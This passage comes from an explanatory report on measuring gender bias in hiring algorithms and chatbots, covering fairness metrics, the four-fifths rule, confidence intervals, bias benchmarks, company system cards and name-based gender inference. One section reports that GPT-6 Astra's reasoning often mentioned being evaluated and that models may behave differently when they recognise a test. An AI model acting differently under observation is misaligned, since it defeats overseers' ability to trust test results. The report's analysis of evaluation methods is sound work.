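Anyone who requires equal precision must therefore give up one of the other two. To match the men's precision of 89% while still selecting 80% of qualified women, the tool would have to select 30 unqualified women instead of 70. Unqualified women would then have a 4.3% chance of selection, compared with 10% for unqualified men. The tool would select 270 women in all, so the impact ratio would fall to 0.60.

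Giving up equal true positive rates is worse. With a 10% false positive rate, women's precision could match the men's only if the tool selected 187% of the qualified women, which is impossible. The tool could instead lower the men's precision to 77%, but only by rejecting about two thirds of the qualified men. Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, it is best to let precision differ and keep the error rates equal.

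Her example was a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so a program with equally reliable labels was bound to have unequal error rates.

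Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They require that scores be calibrated, that qualified women and qualified men have the same average score, x, and that unqualified women and unqualified men have the same average score, y. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate, p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y. This simplifies to y = 1 − x for the men in the example and y = 0.43 × (1 − x) for the women. Both equations can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that every qualified person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

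There are two exceptions. One is perfect prediction, as in that last case, though a yes-or-no tool can also avoid the conflict while missing some qualified people, provided it never selects an unqualified one. The other is equal base rates. If 40% of the women and 40% of the men were qualified, the algebra would be the same for both groups, so their rates would not have to differ.

### Near enough may be possible

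The proofs concern exact equality, which hardly anybody needs. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. They found, with support from experiments on five real datasets, that many models can come close to equalizing precision, false positive rates and false negative rates at the same time, even when base rates differ moderately. Near-equality was often easier to achieve when the system had few places to give out, such as a limited number of interviews.

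The hiring tool is close to meeting a tolerance of 5 points. If it selected 6% of unqualified women instead of 10%, and still selected 80% of qualified women, its precision would be 85% for women and 89% for men. But it would have to reject 28 more unqualified women without losing any of the qualified women it now selects. A stricter cut-off would usually lose some of them, so the developer would need better information about the women.

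A more accurate tool has a smaller gap in precision between men and women. If it selected 95% of qualified people and 2% of unqualified people in both groups, precision would be 98% for men and 95% for women. This fits the approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which says that a system can nearly satisfy all their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because "nearly" can include predictions that are fairly far from perfect or base rates that are fairly far from equal.

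Even so, the more accurate tool does not achieve demographic parity. Its impact ratio is 0.62, and further improvement would push it towards 0.60, the ratio of the base rates. The conflict that matters for lawmakers is between the error measures and equal selection rates. A good developer can often bring the error measures close together, but cannot also equalise selection rates when the base rates are far apart.

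### Who decides who is qualified?

The example so far assumes that we know which applicants are qualified. In practice an auditor has only a record, such as managers' ratings, which may be biased in the same way as the promotion decisions discussed earlier.

Suppose 400 of the women are qualified, but managers wrongly rated 100 of them as unqualified. A tool that learned from such ratings might treat those 100 like other women rated unqualified, and select 10 of them. An auditor who uses the same ratings will still calculate a true positive rate of 80% for women (240 of the 300 rated qualified) and conclude that equalised odds holds. The true rate is 250 out of 400, or 62.5%, so the audit misses a gap of 17.5 points.

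Chouldechova acknowledges this limit in her analysis. The COMPAS data recorded whether the authorities caught someone reoffending, and in the figures she cites, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the authorities catch one group more readily than another, the measured base rates will be wrong, and so will any finding about fairness. These errors can go in either direction, so a gap in base rates doesn't prove that the record is biased against women.

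A record can also be accurate and still reflect past discrimination, which Napolitano gives as one reason why base rates may differ. If local firms refused for years to train women as electricians, fewer women will have the licence today, and the job does require the licence. Better data wouldn't change the base rate. No metric can settle who is responsible for correcting the shortage. People who favour demographic parity may argue that employers should address a shortage that employers created, while their opponents may argue that a firm which never refused anyone shouldn't have to hire unlicensed electricians.

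Employers also rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed. To estimate a true positive rate, they would have to get experts to reassess a sample of rejected applications, or hire a few of those applicants and see how they perform. To calculate selection rates, they only have to count the applicants and those selected. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who audit such tools professionally, say this makes New York City's choice of the impact ratio understandable. They also warn that equal ratios don't show that a tool judges qualifications accurately, as the example of drawing names from a hat shows.

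A reasonable compromise is to report selection rates for every system, and to add error rates when there is a trustworthy record of who was qualified. If only one of these measures shows a gap between women and men, the auditor should investigate the record before deciding that the gap is harmless.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.69 is below this threshold, but the tool would pass if it selected 360 women instead of 310. A careful review of the rejected applications might find the additional 50 among the 60 qualified women the tool missed.

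Failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts put more weight on tests of statistical significance, and an employer may be able to justify the gap, so a tool with a ratio of 0.75 may be lawful and one with a ratio of 0.85 may be unlawful. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists have mistaken a regulator's rule of thumb for the law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the rule the "dominant legal test for adverse impact".

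Software has spread the mistake of applying the 0.8 threshold to measures other than selection rates, the only measure the Guidelines apply it to. *fairmodels* (2021), a toolkit for checking models for bias, applies the threshold to all its fairness metrics by default, although it lets users change the setting and advises them to consider whether it suits their case. The threshold can be far too lenient for other metrics. If a tool selects 95% of qualified men and 76% of qualified women, the ratio is 0.80 and the tool passes, even though it rejects qualified women at nearly five times the rate of qualified men (24% against 5%).

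Even when an audit uses selection rates, the impact ratio depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. A tool that passes 99% of men and 98% of women has an impact ratio of 0.99, but it rejects women twice as often. If 1% of male applicants and 0.7% of female applicants are hired, the ratio is 0.70, but the gap is three per thousand applicants. Readers need both selection rates to interpret the ratio.

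The choice of whom to compare can matter more than any threshold. Watkins and colleagues ask whether a fire service in Brooklyn should compare its recruits with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and courts have rejected claims that used too broad a population. Combining data from different jobs can also mislead. An employer might select 60% of applicants of either sex for warehouse work and 20% for office work. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the warehouse, and 200 men and 800 women to the office, the employer selects 520 men and 280 women. The overall impact ratio is 0.54, although women and men had the same chance of selection for each job.

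The rule may not survive much longer as federal policy. In June 2026 the US Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion on the main federal ban on job discrimination. It concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ban, plans to rescind the Guidelines. Its agenda listed January 2027 as the effective date, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The government's personnel office has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, according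 to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

Disparate-impact liability is part of the statute, so rescinding the Guidelines won't abolish it. Private plaintiffs and state regulators can still bring claims, and they will need a way to show that a gap is large enough to matter.

### How much of the gap is chance?

The four-fifths rule also doesn't account for the number of people compared. Suppose an employer hires 15 of 60 men and 7 of 40 women. The rates are 25% and 17.5%, so the ratio is 0.70, which fails. If the employer had hired two more women, the ratio would be 0.90, which passes.

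Significance tests address this by calculating how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if women and men had the same prospects. This probability, called the p-value, is about 0.38 here using a chi-squared test and about 0.46 using Fisher's exact test, which is safer with small numbers. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is well within what chance could produce.

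Small employers will often fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If each of these 100 applicants had the same 22% chance of being hired, one sex's hiring rate would still be less than 80% of the other's in about 55% of hiring rounds.

A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value because it shows which gaps are compatible with the data. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people with selection rates r₁ and r₂, the usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

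(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁) ÷ n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂) ÷ n₂]

In the small example, this is 7.5 points plus or minus 16. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 24 points in favour of men to 9 points in favour of women. For the impact ratio, the auditor calculates a factor from the numbers selected, s₁ and s₂, then divides and multiplies the ratio by it:

factor = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − r₁) ÷ s₁ + (1 − r₂) ÷ s₂])

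Here the factor is 2.23, so the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.56. These data can't distinguish an employer that hires women at about a third of the men's rate from one that hires them at one and a half times that rate. If the true rates were 25% and 17.5%, the employer would need roughly 460 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of a significant result.

With very large samples the problem is reversed, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. Suppose an advertising or credit system considers 100,000 men and 100,000 women and selects 50% of the men and 48.5% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.97, which passes easily. Yet chance would produce such a gap less than once in a billion trials, and the interval for the difference is narrow, from 1.1 to 1.9 points. At the men's rate, the system would have selected 1,500 more women. But statistical significance shows only that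 the gap is real, not whether 1.5 points is large enough to justify action.

The Guidelines allow for both problems. Under them, a larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. People who turn the rule into code tend to leave these qualifications out.

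Error rates are affected even more by chance, because each is calculated from only part of the group. If 12 of the 40 women are qualified, changing the decision about one of them changes the true positive rate by about 8 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true rates are known, which is reasonable in a mathematical paper but not in an audit of a firm with 100 applicants.

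### What a sound report contains

A bias report should give the size of the gap, its confidence interval and a tolerance that somebody fixed before the test. It should also give the underlying counts, so that readers who prefer another metric can calculate it. For the hiring tool, the first lines might read like this:

| Measure | Women | Men | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 31.0% | 45.0% | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.2) |
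| True positive rate | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 points (−5.7 to 5.7) |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 points (−3.4 to 3.4) |
| Precision | 77.4% | 88.9% | 11.5 points (6.0 to 17.0) |

The impact ratio of 0.69 has an interval of 0.61 to 0.77, so chance is not a plausible explanation for its falling below 0.80.

The true positive rates were identical, but only 300 women and 500 men were qualified, so the data are compatible with a gap of up to 5.7 points either way. Under the draft EU standard, the developer could claim success with a tolerance of 10 points but not with one of 5.

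Like that draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), an international technical specification, places acceptance criteria at the start of a project, before testing. Someone has to choose the tolerance, which is how many qualified women a tool may miss, relative to qualified men, before its owner must fix it or stop using it. The tolerance cannot be derived from the interval or the p-value.

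## How is gender bias measured in a chatbot or other general-purpose model?

The measures for hiring tools need a decision, a fixed group of applicants and a record of who was qualified. A chatbot usually has none of these. When a user asks for a bedtime story about a nurse or advice on asking for a pay rise, the chatbot doesn't select or reject anyone, so there is no selection rate to compare. The nurse in the story has no correct gender, so there is no true positive rate either. The group affected is also unclear, since it could be the users, the people they ask about or everyone who reads the result. In addition, the same request can give a different answer each time, because LLMs choose their words partly at random.

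If an employer asks the chatbot to sort résumés, the earlier metrics apply, because there are applicants and selections to count. For other uses, researchers have to create a situation in which gender could make a difference, then measure whether it does. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that rules can't prescribe fair outcomes for general-purpose AI, but can prescribe how companies evaluate their systems and what they disclose. How well such rules work depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

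### Word associations and pronouns

Early tests examined word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a program uses to represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). One version tests whether men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers. For each name, the tester takes its average similarity to career words and subtracts its average similarity to family words. Then:

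effect size = (average for men's names − average for women's names) ÷ standard deviation across all the names

If the averages are 0.10 for men's names and −0.06 for women's, and the standard deviation is 0.10, the effect size is 1.6. The maximum is about 2. Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 in embeddings trained on web text.

Users never see an embedding, so researchers also tested a task that programs perform, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The surgeon called the nurse and instructed her to prepare for surgery," the pronoun refers to the nurse, and it still does if "her" becomes "him". A program that gets only the "her" version right is relying on a stereotype. Zhao and colleagues built WinoBias (2018) from 3,160 sentences about people in various occupations. The three systems they tested scored an average of 21.1 points higher when the correct answer matched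 the stereotype.

Current LLMs rarely make such mistakes in plain sentences, so some researchers examine the probabilities the models assign to words. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) checked whether six small open models gave "him" or "her" the higher probability in each sentence, and compared the results with people's judgements of which version was stereotyped. On WinoBias, the models matched the stereotype in 51% to 69% of cases.

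A result near 50% could come from a model with no stereotypes or, if half the sentences have a male stereotype, from one that always prefers "him". The result also depends on which sentences are used. Falcon3-7B followed the stereotype more than four of the other five models on WinoBias and on Winogender, a similar set. On a third set, GenderLex, it followed the stereotype least of all six, so a vendor could truthfully describe it as one of the worst of the group or as the best.

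### Questions the text can't answer

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, consists of multiple-choice questions about short passages. For example, a passage might say that a brother and sister both took a maths exam, and the question might ask who failed. The options are the brother, the sister and "unknown". Since the passage doesn't say, "unknown" is correct, and choosing the sister follows a stereotype. Another version adds that the brother failed, which makes "the brother" the correct answer. BBQ also asks the reverse question, here who did well, to catch models that pick the same person whichever question is asked.

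For ambiguous passages, the bias score is:

score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1]

Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" 90 times out of 100, and 8 of its other 10 answers follow the stereotype. Its score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.06. That looks negligible on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the model followed the stereotype in 80% of the answers where it chose a person.

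The formula simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of answers that go against the stereotype, divided by the total. Very different models can therefore have the same score.

| "Unknown" (correct) | Follows stereotype | Goes against stereotype | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 33 | 27 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.00 |

The last model gives an unsupported answer to every question and still gets a perfect bias score, so accuracy has to appear next to that score. Uneven results can also arise by chance. A model that picked people by tossing a coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time.

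The score also doesn't show which gender the model favours. If the model always picks the man when asked who did something bad or failed at something, its answer will match the stereotype when the question is who started a fight and go against it when the question is who failed maths. Over a balanced set of questions, these answers cancel out in the score. A mandate that covers bias in either direction would need separate results for women and men.

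### Changing only the name

In a name-swap test, the tester runs the same input twice, changing only the gender cue. For example, the tester might ask a chatbot to write a reference for Emily, then one for James, and compare the letters. A single pair proves little, because two letters for Emily would also differ. The tester needs to run the prompt many times with each name and show that letters for different names differ more than letters for the same name.

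The comparison is simplest when the output is a yes or no. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to write small programs for tasks such as judging credit risk. They ran each program on records of real people, then changed only one attribute, such as sex, and ran it again. They counted a program as biased if the change altered its decisions for more than 10% of people. The overall score is the share of biased programs.

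Chen and colleagues say their 10% threshold has no theoretical basis. They took an upper limit of 20% from the four-fifths rule and chose a lower figure. But that rule compares selection rates, while their threshold applies to the share of decisions that change when an applicant's sex is changed. A program that would decide differently for 9% of applicants therefore counts as unbiased, though each of those people, 90 in every 1,000, might have a claim under discrimination law.

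A name-swap test gives good evidence of disparate treatment because only the name changes, but it gives much weaker evidence of disparate impact. The rule that rejected applicants with a career gap would pass every swap, since Emily and James would have the same gap. And some answers should change with gender, such as the normal range for haemoglobin.

### OpenAI's test on real conversations

Most name-swap tests use invented requests, but OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes one that used real requests. The study was about "first-person fairness", meaning how ChatGPT treats its own users rather than the people they ask about. ChatGPT often knows a user's name because people give it when they want help with an email, and ChatGPT can remember it later.

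The researchers took real requests and generated answers as if users with different names had sent them. In one example, a user asked an older model for simple projects for "ECE". The model suggested early childhood education projects when the user had a woman's name, and electrical and computer engineering projects when the user had a man's name.

Because there were millions of answers and the conversations were private, the researchers used GPT-4o as the judge. They gave it a request and two answers, without telling it which name had produced which, and asked whether giving one answer to women and the other to men would reflect a harmful stereotype. Two answers can differ by chance in a way that fits a stereotype, so the researchers checked whether such cases were more common than chance would produce. They also compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's ratings of a set of publicly available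 chats. The ratings agreed more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race and ethnicity.

The study covered six models and 66 kinds of task. Accuracy and the rate of invented facts were the same whatever gender the name suggested. Harmful stereotypes appeared in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate. Stereotypes were more common in long, open-ended tasks than in short ones, and most common with the prompt "Write a story".

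OpenAI also says that less than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. The 0.1% figure, by contrast, is a share of all cases, including those where the name made no difference. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 1,000 stereotyped differences. Few users would notice one, because they see only the answer for their own name.

Agreement of 90% is less reassuring when stereotyped pairs are this rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pairs are truly stereotyped, and the judge catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 1,089 pairs, of which 999 are false alarms. Subtracting the number expected by chance removes the false alarms if the judge makes them equally often in both directions, but not if it flags a stereotype when a woman gets the recipe and misses one when a man gets the power tools.

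The results also depend on what counts as harmful. Users with female-sounding names got more stories with female protagonists. Some users would welcome this, as OpenAI acknowledges, and others wouldn't. It is a gender bias in the sense of a systematic difference, but the 0.1% figure includes it only where the judge rated it harmful. The study covered mainly English conversations and common American names, and it considered only two genders.

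### Stories and pictures

Other researchers count patterns in what a model writes. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied how LLMs connect gender with 62 places, from kitchens to sports fields. GPT-4 wrote 5,580 very short stories, each set in one of these places and about a man, a woman, or both. The researchers then looked at which adjectives went with which gender, and who acted and who was acted upon.

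For adjectives, they used the odds ratio. Suppose "lonely" makes up 30 of every 1,000 adjectives in stories about men and 10 of every 1,000 in stories about women. The odds are 30 to 970 and 10 to 990, and dividing the first by the second gives about 3.1. In the actual stories, words such as "gray" and "lonely" were more common in stories about men, while stories about women had brighter and more sensory settings. An odds ratio can't determine whether that is unfair to men, who come across as miserable, or to women, who come across as decorative.

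Su and colleagues also asked six models directly whether men or women were more likely to be found in each place, 30 times per place. They measured the strength of each preference as 1 − H(p), where p is the share of answers naming one gender and H is entropy, a measure of how mixed the answers are:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The strength of a preference is 0 for an even split and 1 when the model gives the same answer every time. GPT-4 had a statistically significant preference in 55 of the 62 places. With 30 answers, a split of 21 to 9 is enough to be significant but has a strength of only 0.12, while a split of 29 to 1 has a strength of 0.79. The number of significant places therefore doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

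For image generators, the tester counts the women pictured and compares their share with one of the reference figures discussed earlier, 50% or the share in the actual workforce. The calculation should go occupation by occupation:

average gap = average, over all occupations, of |share of women pictured − reference share|

Suppose an image generator draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman. The average gap from 50% women across the two occupations is 50 percentage points, the largest possible. Pooling equal numbers of engineers and nurses hides this gap, because exactly 50% of the combined images show women.

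Small samples are a problem here too. If 91 of 100 generated nurses are women, the generator's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%, so the test can't show that it differs from the 87% in American hospitals and clinics. Counting also doesn't measure what the people are shown doing. A generator could draw equal numbers of female and male surgeons but always show a man leading the operation.

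### What companies reported in 2026

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have favoured different bias tests. The bias sections of OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 (July 2026) are devoted to first-person fairness. That test doesn't cover how the model describes or judges people other than the user. In Bolzoni and Capraro's experiment, GPT-5.5 was far more willing to accept the abuse of a man than of a woman. A good first-person fairness score would not be evidence against that finding.

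OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) begins with seven points about safety, covering risks such as cyberattacks, attempts to trick the model and misbehaviour by the model. None of the seven concerns bias, and the chapters on harmful requests, health, hallucinations and alignment contain no gender-bias test.

Anthropic has used BBQ to test Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, reports 100% accuracy on ambiguous questions and a bias score of 0.01%. Perfect accuracy would make the bias score zero, so the 100% is presumably rounded. When the passage did give the answer, accuracy was 84.6%, down from 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures combine gender with race, age, religion and the other characteristics BBQ covers, so they don't show how the model did on gender alone.

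The other bias test in that summary compares how the model handles opposing political views. The test is close to what the White House budget office suggested for American government contracts, but it is of little use for measuring gender bias.

Later cards put such tests under a broader heading. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes its results on "bias and integrity", among other areas, as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. A buyer can infer that Opus 5 is probably no worse than Opus 4.8 in this area, but not how biased either model is. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) also includes bias and integrity in its standard tests.

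### Bad questions and misleading scores

A test can only support a compliance claim if its questions measure what they are supposed to. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four well-known test sets, including WinoBias, and found many items with unclear stereotypes, bad grammar or comparisons that didn't isolate the group in question. Suppose an item compares the probability of "The woman was a terrible driver" with that of "The man was a plumber". A difference could come from the gender, the insult or the job, so neither a vendor nor a regulator could rely on the result to show whether the model is biased.

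Even well-written test questions may not predict how a model behaves in use. Lum and colleagues compared standard tests of gender and occupation with more realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories. The model that was least biased on the standard tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the realistic tasks. Low bias on a standard test such as WinoBias is therefore weak evidence that a model will write fair stories.

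Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, are more optimistic about testing associations. They took details such as occupation, marital status and smoking from 958 French patient records and removed the signs of gender. Nine models then guessed each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain. The bias score is the typical distance from 4 (the square root of the average squared distance) and is positive if the guesses lean male. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.25, which means it tended to guess confidently that patients were men, although men made up 52% of the hospital's patients.

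Ngo and colleagues argue that such associations can affect care, and give an example in which a model suggested menstrual problems for a patient recorded as male. The example shows that a model can override a patient's recorded gender, but not that models with higher scores do this more often. Testing that would require giving the same models both the guessing task and a diagnosis task and comparing the results. The score also counts every guess as bias, even a sensible one. If most retired farm workers in the region are men, guessing "male" for one of them partly reflects that fact. The score is therefore a poor basis for a legal threshold, though it may help a hospital decide what to investigate.

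### Wording and refusals

Small changes in wording can change a result, as with the "beautiful" and "corporate" surgeons. One prompt in Chen and colleagues' study told the model to use every attribute in the data, including sex, when writing a credit program. Others left the choice of attributes open or stated that sex was a protected characteristic. If a program uses sex because the prompt required it, that is evidence of how the model follows instructions, and only partly of the model's own tendencies. A vendor that controls the wording can pick one that produces a favourable result. A mandate could reduce this problem by requiring tests with several wordings and a report of the worst result as well as the average.

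Testers also have to decide how to count a model's refusals to answer, and their choice can change the measured bias. In Su and colleagues' study, GPT-4 declined 24.78% of the questions about places, or about 461 of 1,860. Suppose a model answers "women" to 60 questions out of 100, answers "men" to 15 and refuses the other 25. If the tester leaves out the refusals, 80% of the answers are "women". If the tester counts each refusal as half "women" and half "men", the same responses give a share of 72.5%.

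Su and colleagues therefore also examined the probabilities that models assigned to words for men and women. These can reveal a preference that a refusal hides. The preference matters even if users see only the refusal and the model has done what people asked by declining to stereotype anyone, because the next user may phrase the question differently and get an answer. Refusals can also be biased themselves, as when a chatbot helps Emily with her divorce but sends James to a lawyer, so reports should give the refusal rate for each gender separately.

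Another weakness of the forced choice is that some questions have a factual answer. For "Who is more likely to be found in the beauty salon?", the accurate answer is women. Su and colleagues distinguish tasks where a model should be neutral from tasks where it should reflect reality, but they treat these questions as the neutral kind. They also report that the models' associations went well beyond real-world differences, which is better evidence of a problem. Under the American requirement of truthfulness, a vendor might prefer that its model answer accurately rather than refuse.

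### Perfect scores and biased judges

Models now answer nearly all of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly, so those questions no longer distinguish between models. They have also been public since 2022, so newer models may have been trained on them. OpenAI says in its GPT-6 Astra card that it dropped two older security tests because recent models had saturated them, and a saturated bias test needs replacing for the same reason.

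A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of trials grows. If a model produces no stereotypes in 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% standard. That is three times the rate OpenAI found in ChatGPT. A vendor that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs clean results on about 3,000 prompts, and those prompts must resemble what users ask for.

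Free-text answers are now often judged by another LLM. In OpenAI's main example, GPT-4o rated answers from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family. If both had learned to treat a certain description of women as normal, the judge might not flag it. Su and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which character in GPT-4's stories was the leader. If GPT-4o tends to label men as leaders, it will find male leaders even in balanced stories. Human checks help, as long as the checkers' disagreements about stereotypes are smaller than the differences between the models. A compliance report should name the judge, include its instructions and show how often people agreed with it on the stereotyped cases alone.

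### Models that recognise a test

A multiple-choice question about a brother, a sister and an exam looks like a test, and current models often detect when they are being tested. According to the OpenAI card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

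Those tests concerned deception and sabotage. A model that recognises a bias test might answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user, or it might answer the same way. Testers would have to compare its answers in the two situations. Using real requests, as OpenAI did in 2024, makes a test harder to recognise but doesn't remove the problem. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks to GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Real requests are still harder to recognise as a test than a published list of questions, which is a reason to prefer samples from actual use in a mandate.

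### Catching a model that gets worse

Developers can reasonably reply that an imperfect test is still useful, because a test with a consistent error can show change. A company can run a flawed bias test on every new version and investigate when the result changes. On BBQ, Claude Mythos Preview's accuracy on questions with a clear answer was 84.6%, down from 90.9%, even though its headline bias score was almost zero. That drop is too large to be chance in a set of tens of thousands of questions. The model may have become so cautious that it answered "unknown" when the passage named the person, or it may have chosen the wrong person more often, and either problem would be worth fixing.

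OpenAI made the same case for its 2024 method, saying that a single number can't capture harmful stereotypes but that the rate would let it track progress. It added the method to its standard evaluations. This is a strong argument for requiring companies to test, but a weaker one for letting them advertise the result as proof that a model is unbiased, because a measure can track changes in bias without showing how much bias there is.

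Tracking also works only if the test stays the same. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that its graders, datasets and policies change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores with those in earlier cards. If a stricter judge replaces GPT-4o, the measured rate of stereotypes may rise even if the chatbot hasn't changed. A rule meant to catch regressions would need to require developers to test the old and new models on the same questions, with the same judge, and publish both results.

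## How does an auditor know who is a woman and who is a man?

The hiring example began with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and every rate in it depended on knowing each person's gender. A real employer may have only résumés, which often don't state gender. Many lenders may not ask for it, and a chatbot company may know only a user's email address. Before testing real outcomes, an auditor therefore has to find out each person's gender or guess it.

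### Asking, looking it up or inventing people

The best method is to ask people. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* compares ways of getting such data about researchers and rates self-identification as the most valid measure of identity. It is also the only dependable way to find out who is non-binary. But people can usually decline to answer, and those who do may differ from those who answer, since applicants who expect discrimination have the most reason to leave the question blank.

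Official records, such as personnel files, cover almost everyone in an organisation, but they record an administrative category, which may be out of date for someone who has transitioned. An audit of a hiring tool also has to include the applicants the employer rejected, and the employer has no personnel files on them.

Invented applicants avoid the problem, because the tester decides that Emily is a woman. But a name can also suggest ethnicity, religion or class, so swapping one name for another may change more than gender. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) describes the validity and ethical problems of treating names as stand-ins for these characteristics. Invented applicants also can't show how many real women a rule such as the career-gap rule rejects.

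### Guessing from names and photographs

When people haven't been asked their gender, auditors and researchers often infer it from first names. Most tools look up a name in a reference list, such as birth records, and choose the more common gender. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%.

*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared gender guessed from names with the gender reported by 19,924 people who had published social science articles. Genderize.io, the most popular tool, was wrong for 4.6% of them overall, but 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 57% of transgender people and all 139 non-binary people, for whom it has no label. Most of the mislabelled transgender people were also non-binary.

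Error rates also vary a lot between cultures. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial tools on 11,999 marathon runners who had stated their gender. The most accurate, NamSor, was wrong for 0.4% of European runners and 12.8% of Asian runners. Its error rate for Chinese runners was 23.3%. Many Chinese names are used for both sexes, and writing them in the Latin alphabet removes the characters that might have distinguished a man's name from a woman's.

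Guessing gender from names can also be less accurate for some groups than others within one city. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) checked such guesses against a survey of bus passengers in the Washington area. The guesses were 94% correct overall, but least accurate for Asian women.

| People labelled | Tool | Women mislabelled | Men mislabelled |
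|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon runners | NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Marathon runners | Genderize.io | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| Marathon runners | Gender API | 12.1% | 4.7% |
| Chinese social science authors | Genderize.io | 43% | 13% |
| White bus passengers | First-name lookup | 7% | 3% |
| Black bus passengers | First-name lookup | 11% | 7% |
| Asian bus passengers | First-name lookup | 15% | 6% |

An auditor can keep only a tool's high-confidence guesses, but this leaves some people without a label. When Sebo and colleagues required 90% confidence from NamSor, its error rate among labelled runners fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but the share of runners either mislabelled or left without a label rose to 21.7%. The bus study rejected a 90% cut-off because it would have disproportionately affected women and passengers of colour.

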